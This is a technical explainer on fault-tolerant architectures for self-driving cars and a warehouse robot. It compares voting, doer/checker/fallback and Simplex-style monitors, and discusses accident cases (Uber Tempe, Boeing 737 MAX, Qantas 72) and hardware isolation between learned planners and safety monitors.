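In triple modular redundancy, three channels each perform the whole driving task and a voter forwards the majority's command. If one channel freezes and steers left, the other two outvote it and the car keeps driving, whereas a car with a doer/checker pair would have to stop.

Identical channels should produce identical outputs, so a voter can compare them bit by bit. Channels with different software produce slightly different outputs even when all of them work, so the voter has to use inexact voting, which treats outputs as equal if they are close enough. If two channels request steering angles of 0.4° and 0.6° to the right and the frozen one requests 2.0° to the left, a voter with a tolerance of 0.5° identifies the first two as the majority. Angles of 0.0°, 0.4° and 0.8° are harder to resolve because the middle one agrees with both others, but they do not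 agree with each other. A wider tolerance would solve this but would also let more wrong commands count as agreement.

Some disagreements between channels cannot be resolved by combining their outputs numerically. Behind a slow lorry, one channel may brake, another may overtake on the left, and the third may move to the right towards an exit. Each plan may be safe, but their average could be half an overtaking manoeuvre, which would take the car into the corner of the lorry.

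*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a voter for such channels. If at least two channels agree, the voter forwards their command. If all three disagree, or only two remain and they disagree, it forwards nothing and the car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre. If only one channel is active, it forwards whatever that channel sends. This keeps the car moving, but a dangerous command from that channel then reaches the wheels unchecked. Two faulty channels that agree are equally dangerous, because they outvote the correct one.

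### Byzantine faults

A single voter could fail, so this design has two. That makes a Byzantine fault possible, in which a faulty unit sends different information to different receivers. Suppose channel 1 sends both voters the command to brake behind the lorry, and channel 2 sends both the command to overtake it. The faulty channel 3 sends "brake" to the first voter and "overtake" to the second. Each voter finds a majority of two and forwards it, so two correctly working voters send the actuators contradictory commands. If the voters first exchange the messages they have received, they can detect that channel 3 has sent two versions.

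A faulty planner could also bypass a monitor by sending it a harmless trajectory and sending a dangerous one to the switch that controls the actuators. The monitor would approve the harmless trajectory, and the switch would execute the dangerous one. To prevent this, the switch can send a copy of the trajectory it received to the monitor, which compares the two. Koopman and colleagues instead route the data through the monitor, so that the planner has no direct connection to the switch.

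### Doer, checker and fallback

The remaining designs need only one channel that can perform the whole driving task and a second, fallback channel that can bring the car to a safe stop.

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed a version with one main channel, one fallback and one monitor that checks both. Drago and colleagues call it channel-wise doer/checker/fallback. Two identical decision units forward the main channel's commands unless the monitor rejects them. When the main channel freezes and steers left, the monitor calculates that the trajectory leads into the barrier, and the decision units switch to the fallback, which stops the car on the shoulder. The design allows the main channel, the fallback and the monitor to each fail in any way, including a Byzantine one, which is why the decision units return copies of the trajectories they receive. But it assumes that the decision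 units fail only in limited ways. TTTech Auto, a Vienna company that supplies such systems, says in *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* that common techniques such as lockstep can ensure that they do. The company also reports that it explored all possible failure scenarios with a model checker and found the architecture safe.

The layer-wise version comes from the Carnegie Mellon patent. The main planner and the fallback planner each have their own checker, which withholds an unsafe output. The selector forwards the main output if there is one and the fallback's otherwise. If both are missing, it triggers a last-resort stop. With the frozen command, the main output disappears and the fallback takes over. Both planners may fail arbitrarily and the checkers may fail silently, so none of them is fail-operational, but the car as a whole is. Koopman and colleagues point out that the backup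 controller in Simplex must be fail-operational and built to a high standard, because nothing checks it.

They also require every fallback plan to end at a standstill. A car that swerves round a fallen tree and resumes its original speed may meet a boulder that was beyond its sensors' range when it swerved. The fallback's checker stores the last plan it accepted, checks it again at every step, and gives the fallback a limited time to stop the car. When that time runs out, the checker withholds the fallback's output, and the selector triggers the last-resort stop.

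AD-EYE, which builds on the work of Törngren and colleagues, puts a supervisor beside the main channel to continuously calculate the limits within which that channel may drive. The frozen command soon violates these limits, and a separate fallback unit in the supervisor's channel then stops the car, using paths that developers validated in advance. The supervisor can also react to errors that the main channel reports about itself, or to a difference between the planned and actual paths. Törngren and colleagues found it hard to formulate limits that cover every relevant hazard. AD-EYE also has the weakness that Koopman and colleagues criticise in Simplex, because nothing checks the fallback's output.

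All these designs survive the frozen command, but they react differently when another part is the first to fail. The table follows the failure rules that Drago and colleagues give for each design:

| First fault | Three channels with voting | Channel-wise | Layer-wise | AD-EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel sends dangerous commands | the others outvote it and the car drives on | fallback stops the car | fallback stops the car | fallback stops the car |
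| Checker of the main channel falls silent | no checker | stored stop | fallback stops the car | stored stop |
| Fallback falls silent | no fallback | main channel stops the car | car drives on | main channel stops the car |

A stored stop is a manoeuvre that the car calculates in advance and can execute without a working planner. It can include steering for a curve but cannot react to a vehicle that changes lanes in front of the car.

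### Comparing the designs for a motorway pilot

Drago and colleagues compared the four designs for a Level 4 car that drives itself on motorways. They modelled each as a stochastic activity network, a diagram in which tokens represent working parts and random events move the tokens. The model assumes that each part fails at a constant average rate and is never repaired. Every car eventually reaches either a safe stop or an unsafe state, meaning a loss of control or another hazardous outcome. A numerical solver calculates the probability of each outcome over time.

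The parameters are the same for all four designs, apart from disagreement, which only affects voting:

| Parameter | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour of a complex part (driving channel, monitor, fallback) | 10⁻⁵ | fixed |
| Failures per hour of a simple part (voter, selector, decision unit) | 10⁻⁶ | fixed |
| Share of complex-part failures that are independent | 0.875 | 0.80 or 0.85 (the paper gives both) to 0.95 |
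| Probability that a failed complex part sends wrong output instead of none | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Probability that a stored stop succeeds | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Disagreements per hour between working channels | three variants | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ |

They followed the cars for up to 35,000 operating hours and also calculated how they would end if they ran until every one had stopped. The designs rank as follows:

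| Design | Avoiding an unsafe state up to 35,000 hours | Mean time until the car stops for good | Probability that the final stop is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | best | shorter than voting with 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | similar to voting with 10⁻⁶ |
| Channel-wise | second | short | second |
| Voting, 10⁻⁶ disagreements | third, but ahead of channel-wise early on | among the two longest | lower than voting with 10⁻⁴ |
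| AD-EYE | fourth | short | best |
| Voting, 10⁻⁵ disagreements | fifth | among the two longest | lower than voting with 10⁻⁴ |
| Voting, 10⁻⁴ disagreements | worst | shortest | best of the voting variants |

The layer-wise design is the safest over the first 35,000 hours but among the worst when every car runs until its journey ends. A car with this design can keep driving after its fallback fails, and if it drives long enough it will have a second failure. The channel-wise design and AD-EYE end the journey after almost any failure, so they rarely have a second.

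A short calculation with the baseline parameters explains most of the early ranking. In the channel-wise design and in AD-EYE, a silent failure of the single monitor or supervisor triggers a stored stop, which fails 15% of the time. The rate of unsafe outcomes from this cause alone is

$$10^{-5} \times 0.875 \times 0.7 \times 0.15 \approx 9 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

Disagreements between voting channels also lead to a stored stop and contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in the three variants. In the layer-wise design, no single failure leads to a stored stop. TTTech Auto names a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for Level 4, about one-ninetieth of the silent monitor's contribution.

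Törngren and colleagues proposed an alternative to the stored stop for when the monitor goes silent. The supervisor sends the main channel a "live signal". If the signal stops, the main channel can detect that it is unsupervised and still steer the car to a safe place. At the study's own rates, the probability that the main channel starts sending dangerous commands during a ten-minute drive is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a 0.15 probability that a stored stop fails. A designer who does not trust a neural planner even for ten minutes could have the fallback drive the car to the safe place instead.

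The sensitivity tests mostly left the order of the mean times to failure unchanged, but they showed that a longer mean time is not always good. When Drago and colleagues raised the probability that a failed part sends wrong output, AD-EYE's mean time increased. One reason they give is that a silent supervisor stops the car immediately, whereas one that sends wrong output may trigger a slower, controlled stop. Another is that nothing checks AD-EYE's fallback, so the car can drive on with a defective one. The model counts those hours as normal operation even though the car has no working fallback. The same change shortened the mean time for all voting variants. It also made unsafe endings more likely for voting and especially for the layer-wise design.

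The success rate of the stored stop did not affect the mean time, since the journey ends whether or not the stop succeeds, but it strongly affected how safely journeys end with AD-EYE and the channel-wise design. A larger share of independent failures shortened the mean time in every design, because separate failures then occur more often. It hardly changed the proportion of safe endings.

### Testing the study's assumptions

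Drago and colleagues describe their results as indicative and have not validated them against real vehicles. Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, and one of them also co-wrote the industry working-group report that supplied the four reference designs and guided the choice of parameters. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome. It is the assignee of a patent by Poledna, Niedrist and colleagues, including Kopetz, on a simple decision unit that selects among complex channels. It has also developed components for a main-and-fallback system with the chipmaker Infineon, according to TrustMotion's *Fail-operational architecture for highly automated driving unveiled*. In TTTech Auto's *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors*, the head of its research laboratory argues for architectures with a monitor. However, the results do not simply favour the company, since Kopetz's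 design came second for safety and did poorly on continuity. Drago and colleagues have also published their models, so others can change the assumptions.

The model's most favourable assumption is that voters, selectors and decision units fail only silently and that no common cause ever disables both units in a pair. But the units in each pair are identical, so a design mistake in one is present in the other. If 10% of selector failures affected both units, this would happen at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the stored stop would also fail in some of these cases, giving 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ unsafe outcomes per hour. If 1% of selector failures corrupted the command instead of blocking it, the two units would add up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Either figure is above TTTech Auto's target. In an account published by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, the working group itself calls sufficient independence between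 subsystems a key challenge.

This assumption probably changes the ranking of the four designs very little, since each ends in two simple parts. It favours all four over an arrangement without a central selector, such as one in which every actuator compares the commands itself. Among the four, it helps voting most, because an inexact voter has to compare three trajectories and is harder to verify than the selector in the layer-wise design, which only has to detect whether an output is present.

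The model uses more pessimistic assumptions for monitors, which it represents as complex parts that fail as often as the driving channels and, when they fail, send wrong verdicts 30% of the time. These assumptions may be realistic for a monitor that must interpret motorway traffic, but they do not fit the checker that Koopman and colleagues propose, which developers build to a high standard so that it fails only silently, or the warehouse robot's monitor, which is a comparator with a short table. The study therefore does not measure the main benefit of a monitor that is small enough to verify.

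The model, however, assumes very reliable planners. With the baseline parameters, a main channel starts to send dangerous commands once in about 330,000 hours, or 36 million kilometres at motorway speed. Showing that a neural planner errs so rarely would take about a million failure-free hours by the 3/*F* rule. The model also treats an error as a permanent breakdown, whereas a network's errors are usually momentary and depend on the situation. For example, low sun on the cameras could cause errors in all three voting channels at once. Törngren and colleagues call such errors performance limitations and leave open whether a supervisor can compensate for them.

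If such errors are frequent, a design that ends the journey after each one will often leave cars on the hard shoulder. *The Safety Shell* (2023) similarly argues that existing methods of handling these errors during driving cannot suitably increase safety without seriously reducing how often the car can complete its journey. It proposes another multi-channel architecture and says that no functional architecture has yet gained wide acceptance.

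The lack of repairs probably distorts the comparison most. For a car that drives one hour a day, 35,000 hours is 96 years. In the model, a three-channel car that loses one channel keeps driving until one of the other two fails, which takes another 50,000 hours on average. If the car had to reach a workshop within ten operating hours, the probability of another independent failure on the way would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴. First failures occur at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independent double failures would occur at about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

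A repair deadline would remove most of the risk that builds up over time in the voting and layer-wise designs. It would not reduce the risk from disagreements between working channels or from a stored stop that fails after the first fault. A designer who wants the car to keep driving after losing a channel therefore has to specify how long it may do so, and the hardware also has to enforce that limit.

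## Giving the monitor its own sensor data

### A monitor that shares the planner's perception

A monitor needs a description of the surroundings before it can check a command. This applies to every checker in the previous section, including AD-EYE's supervisor. The easiest source to use is the list of objects that the planner's perception software already produces.

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor used that list, and the network again mistook the person crouching beside the pallet for part of the load. The network leaves the load off its list of obstacles because the robot is about to collect it, so the nearest object on the list is a rack 8 metres away. The monitor compares 8 metres with the required 3.82, accepts 2.0 m/s, and the robot hits the person. The monitor had no fault, and a proof of its code would still be valid. If the monitor had used the protective scanner instead, it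 would have started to brake when the person was 3.82 metres away.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this problem by modeling the software as a graph in which an error passes along each arrow with some probability. In its initial design, a separate safety detector catches every obstacle that the learned detector misses. The paper then changes the design so that both detectors use the output of the same earlier processing stage. If that stage is faulty and the learned detector misses an obstacle, the probability of an unsafe plan rises from zero to *f*₁*f*₃, where *f*₁ is the probability that a missed obstacle makes the plan unsafe and *f*₃ is the probability that the faulty stage also misleads the safety detector. If both are 0.9, the probability of an unsafe plan is 81%.

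The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but reviewers can use it to check a design by tracing the monitor's inputs back to the sensors and rejecting any path that passes through a stage that the learned detector also depends on. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors never fail, so the theorem does not cover sensor failures.

Chow and colleagues point out that the original Simplex architecture duplicates the controller but not the software that converts raw sensor data into the controller's inputs. In a self-driving car, that software usually contains large neural networks.

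### Verifiable, sound and honest

Chow and colleagues concluded that giving a car's monitor a simpler perception system of its own would not work. They require a monitor to be verifiable (small enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), sound (it prevents the harm across a wide range of typical conditions) and honest (it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk). They argue that a conventional monitor can't be all three, because it would need sophisticated perception to be both sound and honest, and nobody can verify perception that sophisticated.

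Existing systems each lack one of the three properties of soundness, honesty and verifiability. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars have, isn't sound because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances, can be sound and honest, but it isn't verifiable because it relies on the car's full perception system.

Chow and colleagues illustrate the conflict with snow, which reflects the beams of a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances in three dimensions). A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the lidar's points are closer than a critical distance. It would then overlook a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. If the designer lowers the threshold enough to include the motorcycle, snowflakes will trigger the brakes on an empty road. (Chow and colleagues blame the false alarms on a threshold of 90%,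 but a higher threshold produces fewer of them.)

This argument is not a theorem, because it depends on how hard it is to tell obstacles from harmless readings, which is much easier for the warehouse robot than for a car. The robot's monitor is verifiable, since it only compares a distance with a table, and it is sound for people who walk at up to 1.6 m/s. Whether it is honest depends on the building. In an open hall its main fault is that it brakes early for fixed objects. At full speed the robot needs to brake only 1.68 metres from a rack straight ahead, but the monitor treats the rack as a walking person and brakes at 3.82 metres. A false stop delays the robot by a second or two, whereas needless emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

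The same monitor would be useless in a narrow aisle, because racks 1 metre away on both sides would limit the robot to 0.37 m/s if the scanner measured them. The designer can limit the monitored area to a strip of floor ahead, but must then justify ignoring the sides, for example because the racks are solid and nobody can step out of them. The robot must also slow down at every gap between racks, as it does at a blind corner. It can therefore have all three properties, but only if the designer can rely on facts about the building in place of the missing perception and someone makes sure those facts stay true.

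Dust in the air would cause the same problem indoors as snow does outdoors. A common remedy is to brake only when the object appears in two successive sweeps. This delays braking as much as a missed sweep does, so the designer would have to lower the top speed to 1.9 m/s.

### Suppressed braking in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in a 2019 report. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her movement history, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

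The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph, but did not brake. Uber's developers had programmed a one-second delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If the brakes had acted instantly and slowed the car at 7 m/s² from the start of that second, it would still have hit her, but at about 17 mph.

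The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Volvo later ran its own simulations of 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors.

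Uber was trying to solve a real problem, since a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. But delaying the braking to avoid false alarms meant that the system could fail to prevent a real collision, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene. The same one-second delay would be disastrous in the warehouse, where the distance between the robot and a person can shrink by 3.6 metres in that time, almost the scanner's entire range.

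### A lidar detector with provable limits

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes of automated vehicles that had public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected a large object in its path, and in the fourth it had ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of her. The researchers therefore designed a monitor that only has to detect obstacles, without identifying what they are. To avoid a collision, it needs the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

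The monitor processes the lidar data itself, using an existing geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. For each pair of neighbouring beams, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between the two points they hit, which is 0° on flat ground and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm classifies the upper point as part of an obstacle. When two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope changes from 0° to an intermediate angle and then to 90°. The two changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, well above the 10° threshold. This guarantees that the algorithm detects the obstacle, and no comparable argument exists for a neural detector.

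The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for two beams to hit it. This gives a minimum detectable height for each distance, or a maximum distance for each height. If *D* is that maximum distance minus a safety margin, *a* is the car's deceleration and *L* is the delay before it brakes, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues obtained a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). That speed implies that *D* is about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The vertical spacing of the lidar's beams, not its range, determines this limit.

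The delay of 0.01 seconds is too short for real hardware. Bansal and colleagues themselves cite 0.04 seconds for the algorithm alone on an embedded computer. With a total delay of 0.2 seconds, the speed limit falls only to 16.3 m/s, but a car that kept to the published limit would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

They tested the detector on real data from 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes published by Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough from the lidar for the algorithm to work and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found that 7,402 of these were correctly detected. They examined the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into several parts, which left no misses. If the obstacles were independent, the 3/*F* rule would support a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500. But the same vehicle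 appears in many successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s, and deleted the obstacle from the learned detector's output in a third of the runs. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the start. Above the limit, the car collided more often.

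The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it would not protect the person who walks towards the warehouse robot. It also depends on the weather, because haze reduces a lidar's range tenfold by the paper's rule of thumb. The 75-metre lidar in the Waymo data would then reach only 7.5 metres. The algorithm needs a point on the ground in front of the obstacle, and the lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away. That would leave less than a metre of usable range, unless the car had additional lidars for close objects.

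### Using learned lane data to avoid false stops

Perception Simplex has no guarantee against false interventions. Its monitor has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's path. In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor receives the lane boundaries from the learned system. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. The group had earlier proposed this kind of cooperation between the two layers as Synergistic Redundancy.

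Bansal and colleagues tested both designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs per case. In every run, the learned system drove as if the obstacle were not there:

| Controller | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
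| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

They also tested communication in the other direction, where the monitor sends the missed obstacle's location to the planner so that the planner can change lanes before the monitor has to brake. In a different simulator, the car then completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

Bansal and colleagues argue that putting learned data into the monitor does not break the rule about its inputs, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. They also assume that the lane boundaries are correct, and compare this to the usual assumption that the brakes work. They say that a car with wrong lane boundaries may leave its lane whatever its monitor does.

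The comparison with brakes is weak because engineers can test brakes and calculate their failure rate, whereas the lane boundaries come from a neural network. In this experiment, a single end-to-end network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could corrupt both at once. Suppose a lane error alone makes the plan unsafe with a probability of 0.1, a missed obstacle does so with a probability of 0.9, and a lane error misleads the monitor with a probability of 0.9. By Bansal and colleagues' formulas, the probability of an unsafe plan when both errors occur is 0.10 with Perception Simplex, 0.83 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.91 with no monitor. With these values, the monitor in Synergistic Simplex loses most of its benefit when the learned system makes both errors, although they describe the added risk as marginal.

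A designer can often get the same information without a network, by using the speed and steering angle as Aniculaesei and colleagues did.

### Signed sensor readings as evidence

In Certified Control, proposed by Chow and colleagues, the main computer does the difficult perception but must send the monitor a certificate with every proposed action. The certificate contains selected sensor readings. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main computer can leave readings out but cannot invent or alter them. The monitor then checks whether the selected readings are sufficient evidence that the action is safe.

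In snow, the main computer removes the points it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest. Each remaining point proves that the straight line from the lidar to it is clear. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the lane, include every lidar row that falls within the lane, and leave no horizontal gap wider than a set limit. If the main computer mistakes a fallen branch for snow, removing the branch's points leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. The main computer's mistakes can therefore cause false stops but not collisions with obstacles wider than the permitted gap. The design escapes the three-way conflict by making soundness depend on the small monitor and leaving honesty to the unverified computer.

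The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti and rejected those that left out the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared the certificates. Each certificate was about 3 kilobytes and took tens of milliseconds to check.

The check can miss obstacles narrower than the gaps between points. Chow and colleagues' example setting rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. They acknowledge that at 96 metres it would reveal a car but not a motorcycle. A person half a metre wide could be hidden beyond about 53 metres. Narrowing the gaps requires more points, which take longer to check. The signatures also have to cover the time of each reading,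 or a frozen main computer could keep submitting an old certificate from when the road was empty.

Lane markings are harder to certify because they are a convention, not a physical obstacle. Their certificate contains a camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright or sharp edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded or other cars hid it. On a laptop, each check took 0.18 seconds on average, during which a car at 70 mph travels 5.6 metres.

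A bright reflection on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line, which had apparently caused a Tesla to steer towards a barrier. Chow and colleagues therefore added lidar points to the certificate to prove that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor rejected the certificate. However, the main computer calculates where the ground is and supplies no evidence for it, so Chow and colleagues concede that this calculation belongs to the trusted base. The same is true of the matrix that converts the lines between the camera view and a view from above. A wrong matrix could make two unrelated lines appear parallel and correctly spaced.

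### Cameras that watch the workspace

No sensor on the robot can detect a person behind a shelf. NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is software that uses fixed cameras around the building. NVIDIA describes a reference case at a loading dock, where the system determines when an autonomous forklift may safely enter a trailer.

NVIDIA's *Getting Started* describes the chain from camera to robot. Perception software tracks people and vehicles and reports when one enters a zone, crosses a virtual line or comes too close to another. The Safety Event Integrator combines reports of the same event from several cameras, and the Safety Decision Maker decides whether to slow or stop a vehicle. A separate Safety AI Monitor compares each video frame with the camera's normal image quality and warns the integrator if a lens is blocked or a video stream fails.

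According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, such perception software typically includes deep neural networks, so a learned component is again part of the safety function. The Safety AI Monitor does not remove this dependence. If the network overlooks a crouching person in a sharp image, the camera still passes the quality check and the integrator receives no event. NVIDIA runs the blueprint on a computer with a separate safety island, but the island can't correct a missed detection.

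How much this matters depends on what the cameras are allowed to do. If they can only add stops, the robot keeps its scanner and speed limits, so the cameras can only add protection and a missed detection makes the robot no less safe. If they can also permit higher speeds, every missed person is a dangerous failure. NVIDIA advertises this second use, promising higher speeds and closer collaboration when a zone is clear, and claims fewer false stops.

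Suppose cameras allowed the warehouse robot to keep to 2.0 m/s at blind corners instead of slowing down, the robot met ten people an hour at those corners, and the network missed one person in 10,000. The cameras would then wrongly permit full speed once in 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ times per hour, which is a thousand times the upper limit for SIL 2. If the cameras, network and radio link also took 0.5 seconds to deliver a warning to the monitor, the network would have to detect the person at least 4.9 metres from the robot.

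NVIDIA also reports that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, successfully inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. Inspecting a concept does not measure how often the detector misses someone, so a designer who wants the extra speed needs to measure that in the actual building, including for people who crouch, carry boxes or stand partly behind a pallet. The robot should also use the higher speed only while it keeps receiving fresh "clear" messages, so that it returns to the lower speed if a camera or radio link fails.

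### When the monitor's own sensors are wrong

A separate sensor protects the monitor from the planner's errors, but not from errors in the sensor itself. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea. Its MCAS function pushed the nose down if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and that this sensor read about 21° too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia five months later, after another false angle reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

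The aircraft already carried a second sensor that could have revealed the error. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors' readings and does not activate if they differ by 5.5° or more. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The warehouse robot cannot drive safely without its monitor, so it has to stop when its sensor readings conflict.

More sensors help only if the software combines their readings correctly. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 twice pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. Three units supplied the aircraft's angle of attack, and one of them produced brief false spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report, when one value differed too much from the median, the flight computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned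 to the current data. If another spike was present at that moment, they used it as valid data. All the flight computers ran the same algorithm, so having several of them gave no protection against this flaw. The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and investigators knew of no other case in which it had pitched an aircraft down.

The robot can use a much simpler rule because a distance reading that is too short only causes a false stop, while one that is too long can cause a collision. With two scanners covering the same area, the monitor can take the smaller distance in every cycle, without a median, a memory or a delay. A reading that is too long is then dangerous only if the other scanner's reading is also too long at that moment. However, either scanner can now stop the robot, so if each produced one false short reading a day, the robot would stop needlessly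 about twice a day.

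## Separating the enforcement hardware from the learned component

The planner can cause a monitor to fail if the two share hardware, even if the monitor has its own scanner. Neural networks usually run on an accelerator, a processor built for large numbers of multiplications. The accelerator fetches images and stores results by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing memory without going through a processor core. If a bug in the warehouse robot's planner software gives the accelerator too large a transfer length, the accelerator writes past the end of its buffer.

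This runaway transfer can overwrite the monitor's table of minimum distances. If the entry for 2.0 m/s changes from 3.82 metres to zero, the monitor approves that speed whatever the scanner measures. Even if the transfer leaves the table intact, it can keep the memory so busy that the monitor finishes its check too late.

Freedom from interference requires two kinds of isolation. *AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes spatial isolation, where one program cannot change another's data, from temporal isolation, where one program cannot make another fail by blocking something they share. Unless designers guarantee both, the paper explains, all safety functions on a shared platform count as belonging to the highest integrity level among them. Designers would then have to develop the robot's planner as rigorously as its monitor.

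### What two functions on one board can share

| Shared part | How a planner fault reaches the monitor | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor core | The planner's program overwrites the monitor's data or never releases the core | Memory protection, and a separate core for the monitor |
| Direct memory access | A device writes to the monitor's memory without passing the core's protection | A checker between the devices and the memory |
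| Cache | The planner's data displace the monitor's, which then have to come from slower memory | A fixed part of the cache for each function |
| Memory bandwidth | Long transfers keep the memory busy | A data budget for each device, or separate memories |
| Interconnect | A stalled device leaves requests unanswered and blocks other traffic | A time-out that cuts the device off |
| Clock | A slow clock also slows the monitor's timers | A separate oscillator |
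| Power | A surge or a failed regulator corrupts or destroys the monitor | Separate regulators with over-voltage protection |
| Heat | A hot accelerator overheats the monitor | Distance, and a sensor that switches the accelerator off |
| Actuator bus | The planner commands the motors directly, or floods the bus | A gate that is the only connection to the motors |

### Memory protection for processors and devices

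Most processors have a memory protection unit that checks every address a program uses, but it does not check the addresses the accelerator uses. Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026) point out in *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* that even an ordinary application can bypass the protection by instructing a DMA engine to access forbidden memory. The chip therefore needs checkers on the path to the memory, and every request must carry an identifier for the part that issued it.

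Chipmakers have implemented these identifiers in incompatible ways, and some are too coarse. Many chips that use Arm's TrustZone distinguish only two domains. In NXP's S32G processors, all the Cortex-A53 cores in a cluster have the same identifier, so a checker can't distinguish a core running the planner from another in the same cluster running the monitor.

Cunha and colleagues compared three proposed mechanisms for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They built versions of two and tested them in simulation and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure.

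In RISC-V Worlds, every request carries the number of a "world", such as the planner's or the monitor's. The checker compares the request with all its rules at once, which always adds 2 clock cycles. A second mechanism, IOPMP, sorts its rules into groups and searches one group per cycle. It adds 3 cycles at best and 10 if the matching rule is in the eighth group. The researchers did not build a checker for the third mechanism, SmMTT, because it looks up permissions in a table in memory, and the lookup time is hard to predict.

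At 1 GHz, the difference between 2 and 10 cycles is 8 nanoseconds per access. A monitor that accessed memory 10,000 times per decision would lose 80 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the 20 milliseconds the robot's monitor has. The fixed delay is still useful because the designer can calculate the worst-case delay without knowing where each rule is stored.

In a small single-core chip, a checker with 16 rules added about 15% to the area. Cunha and colleagues estimate that storing permissions more compactly would save up to 5% of the area in a chip with many rules and worlds, assuming that the checkers in a larger chip would also add about 15%.

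None of these checkers helps if the planner's side can change the rules. With SmMTT, software on the main processor manages the permissions, and a single fault in that software can undermine isolation across the whole chip. With RISC-V Worlds, a separate high-integrity processor can set the rules at start-up and lock them. The robot's enforcement side should therefore start first and lock the rules before it allows the planner's software to start.

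### Competition for cache and memory

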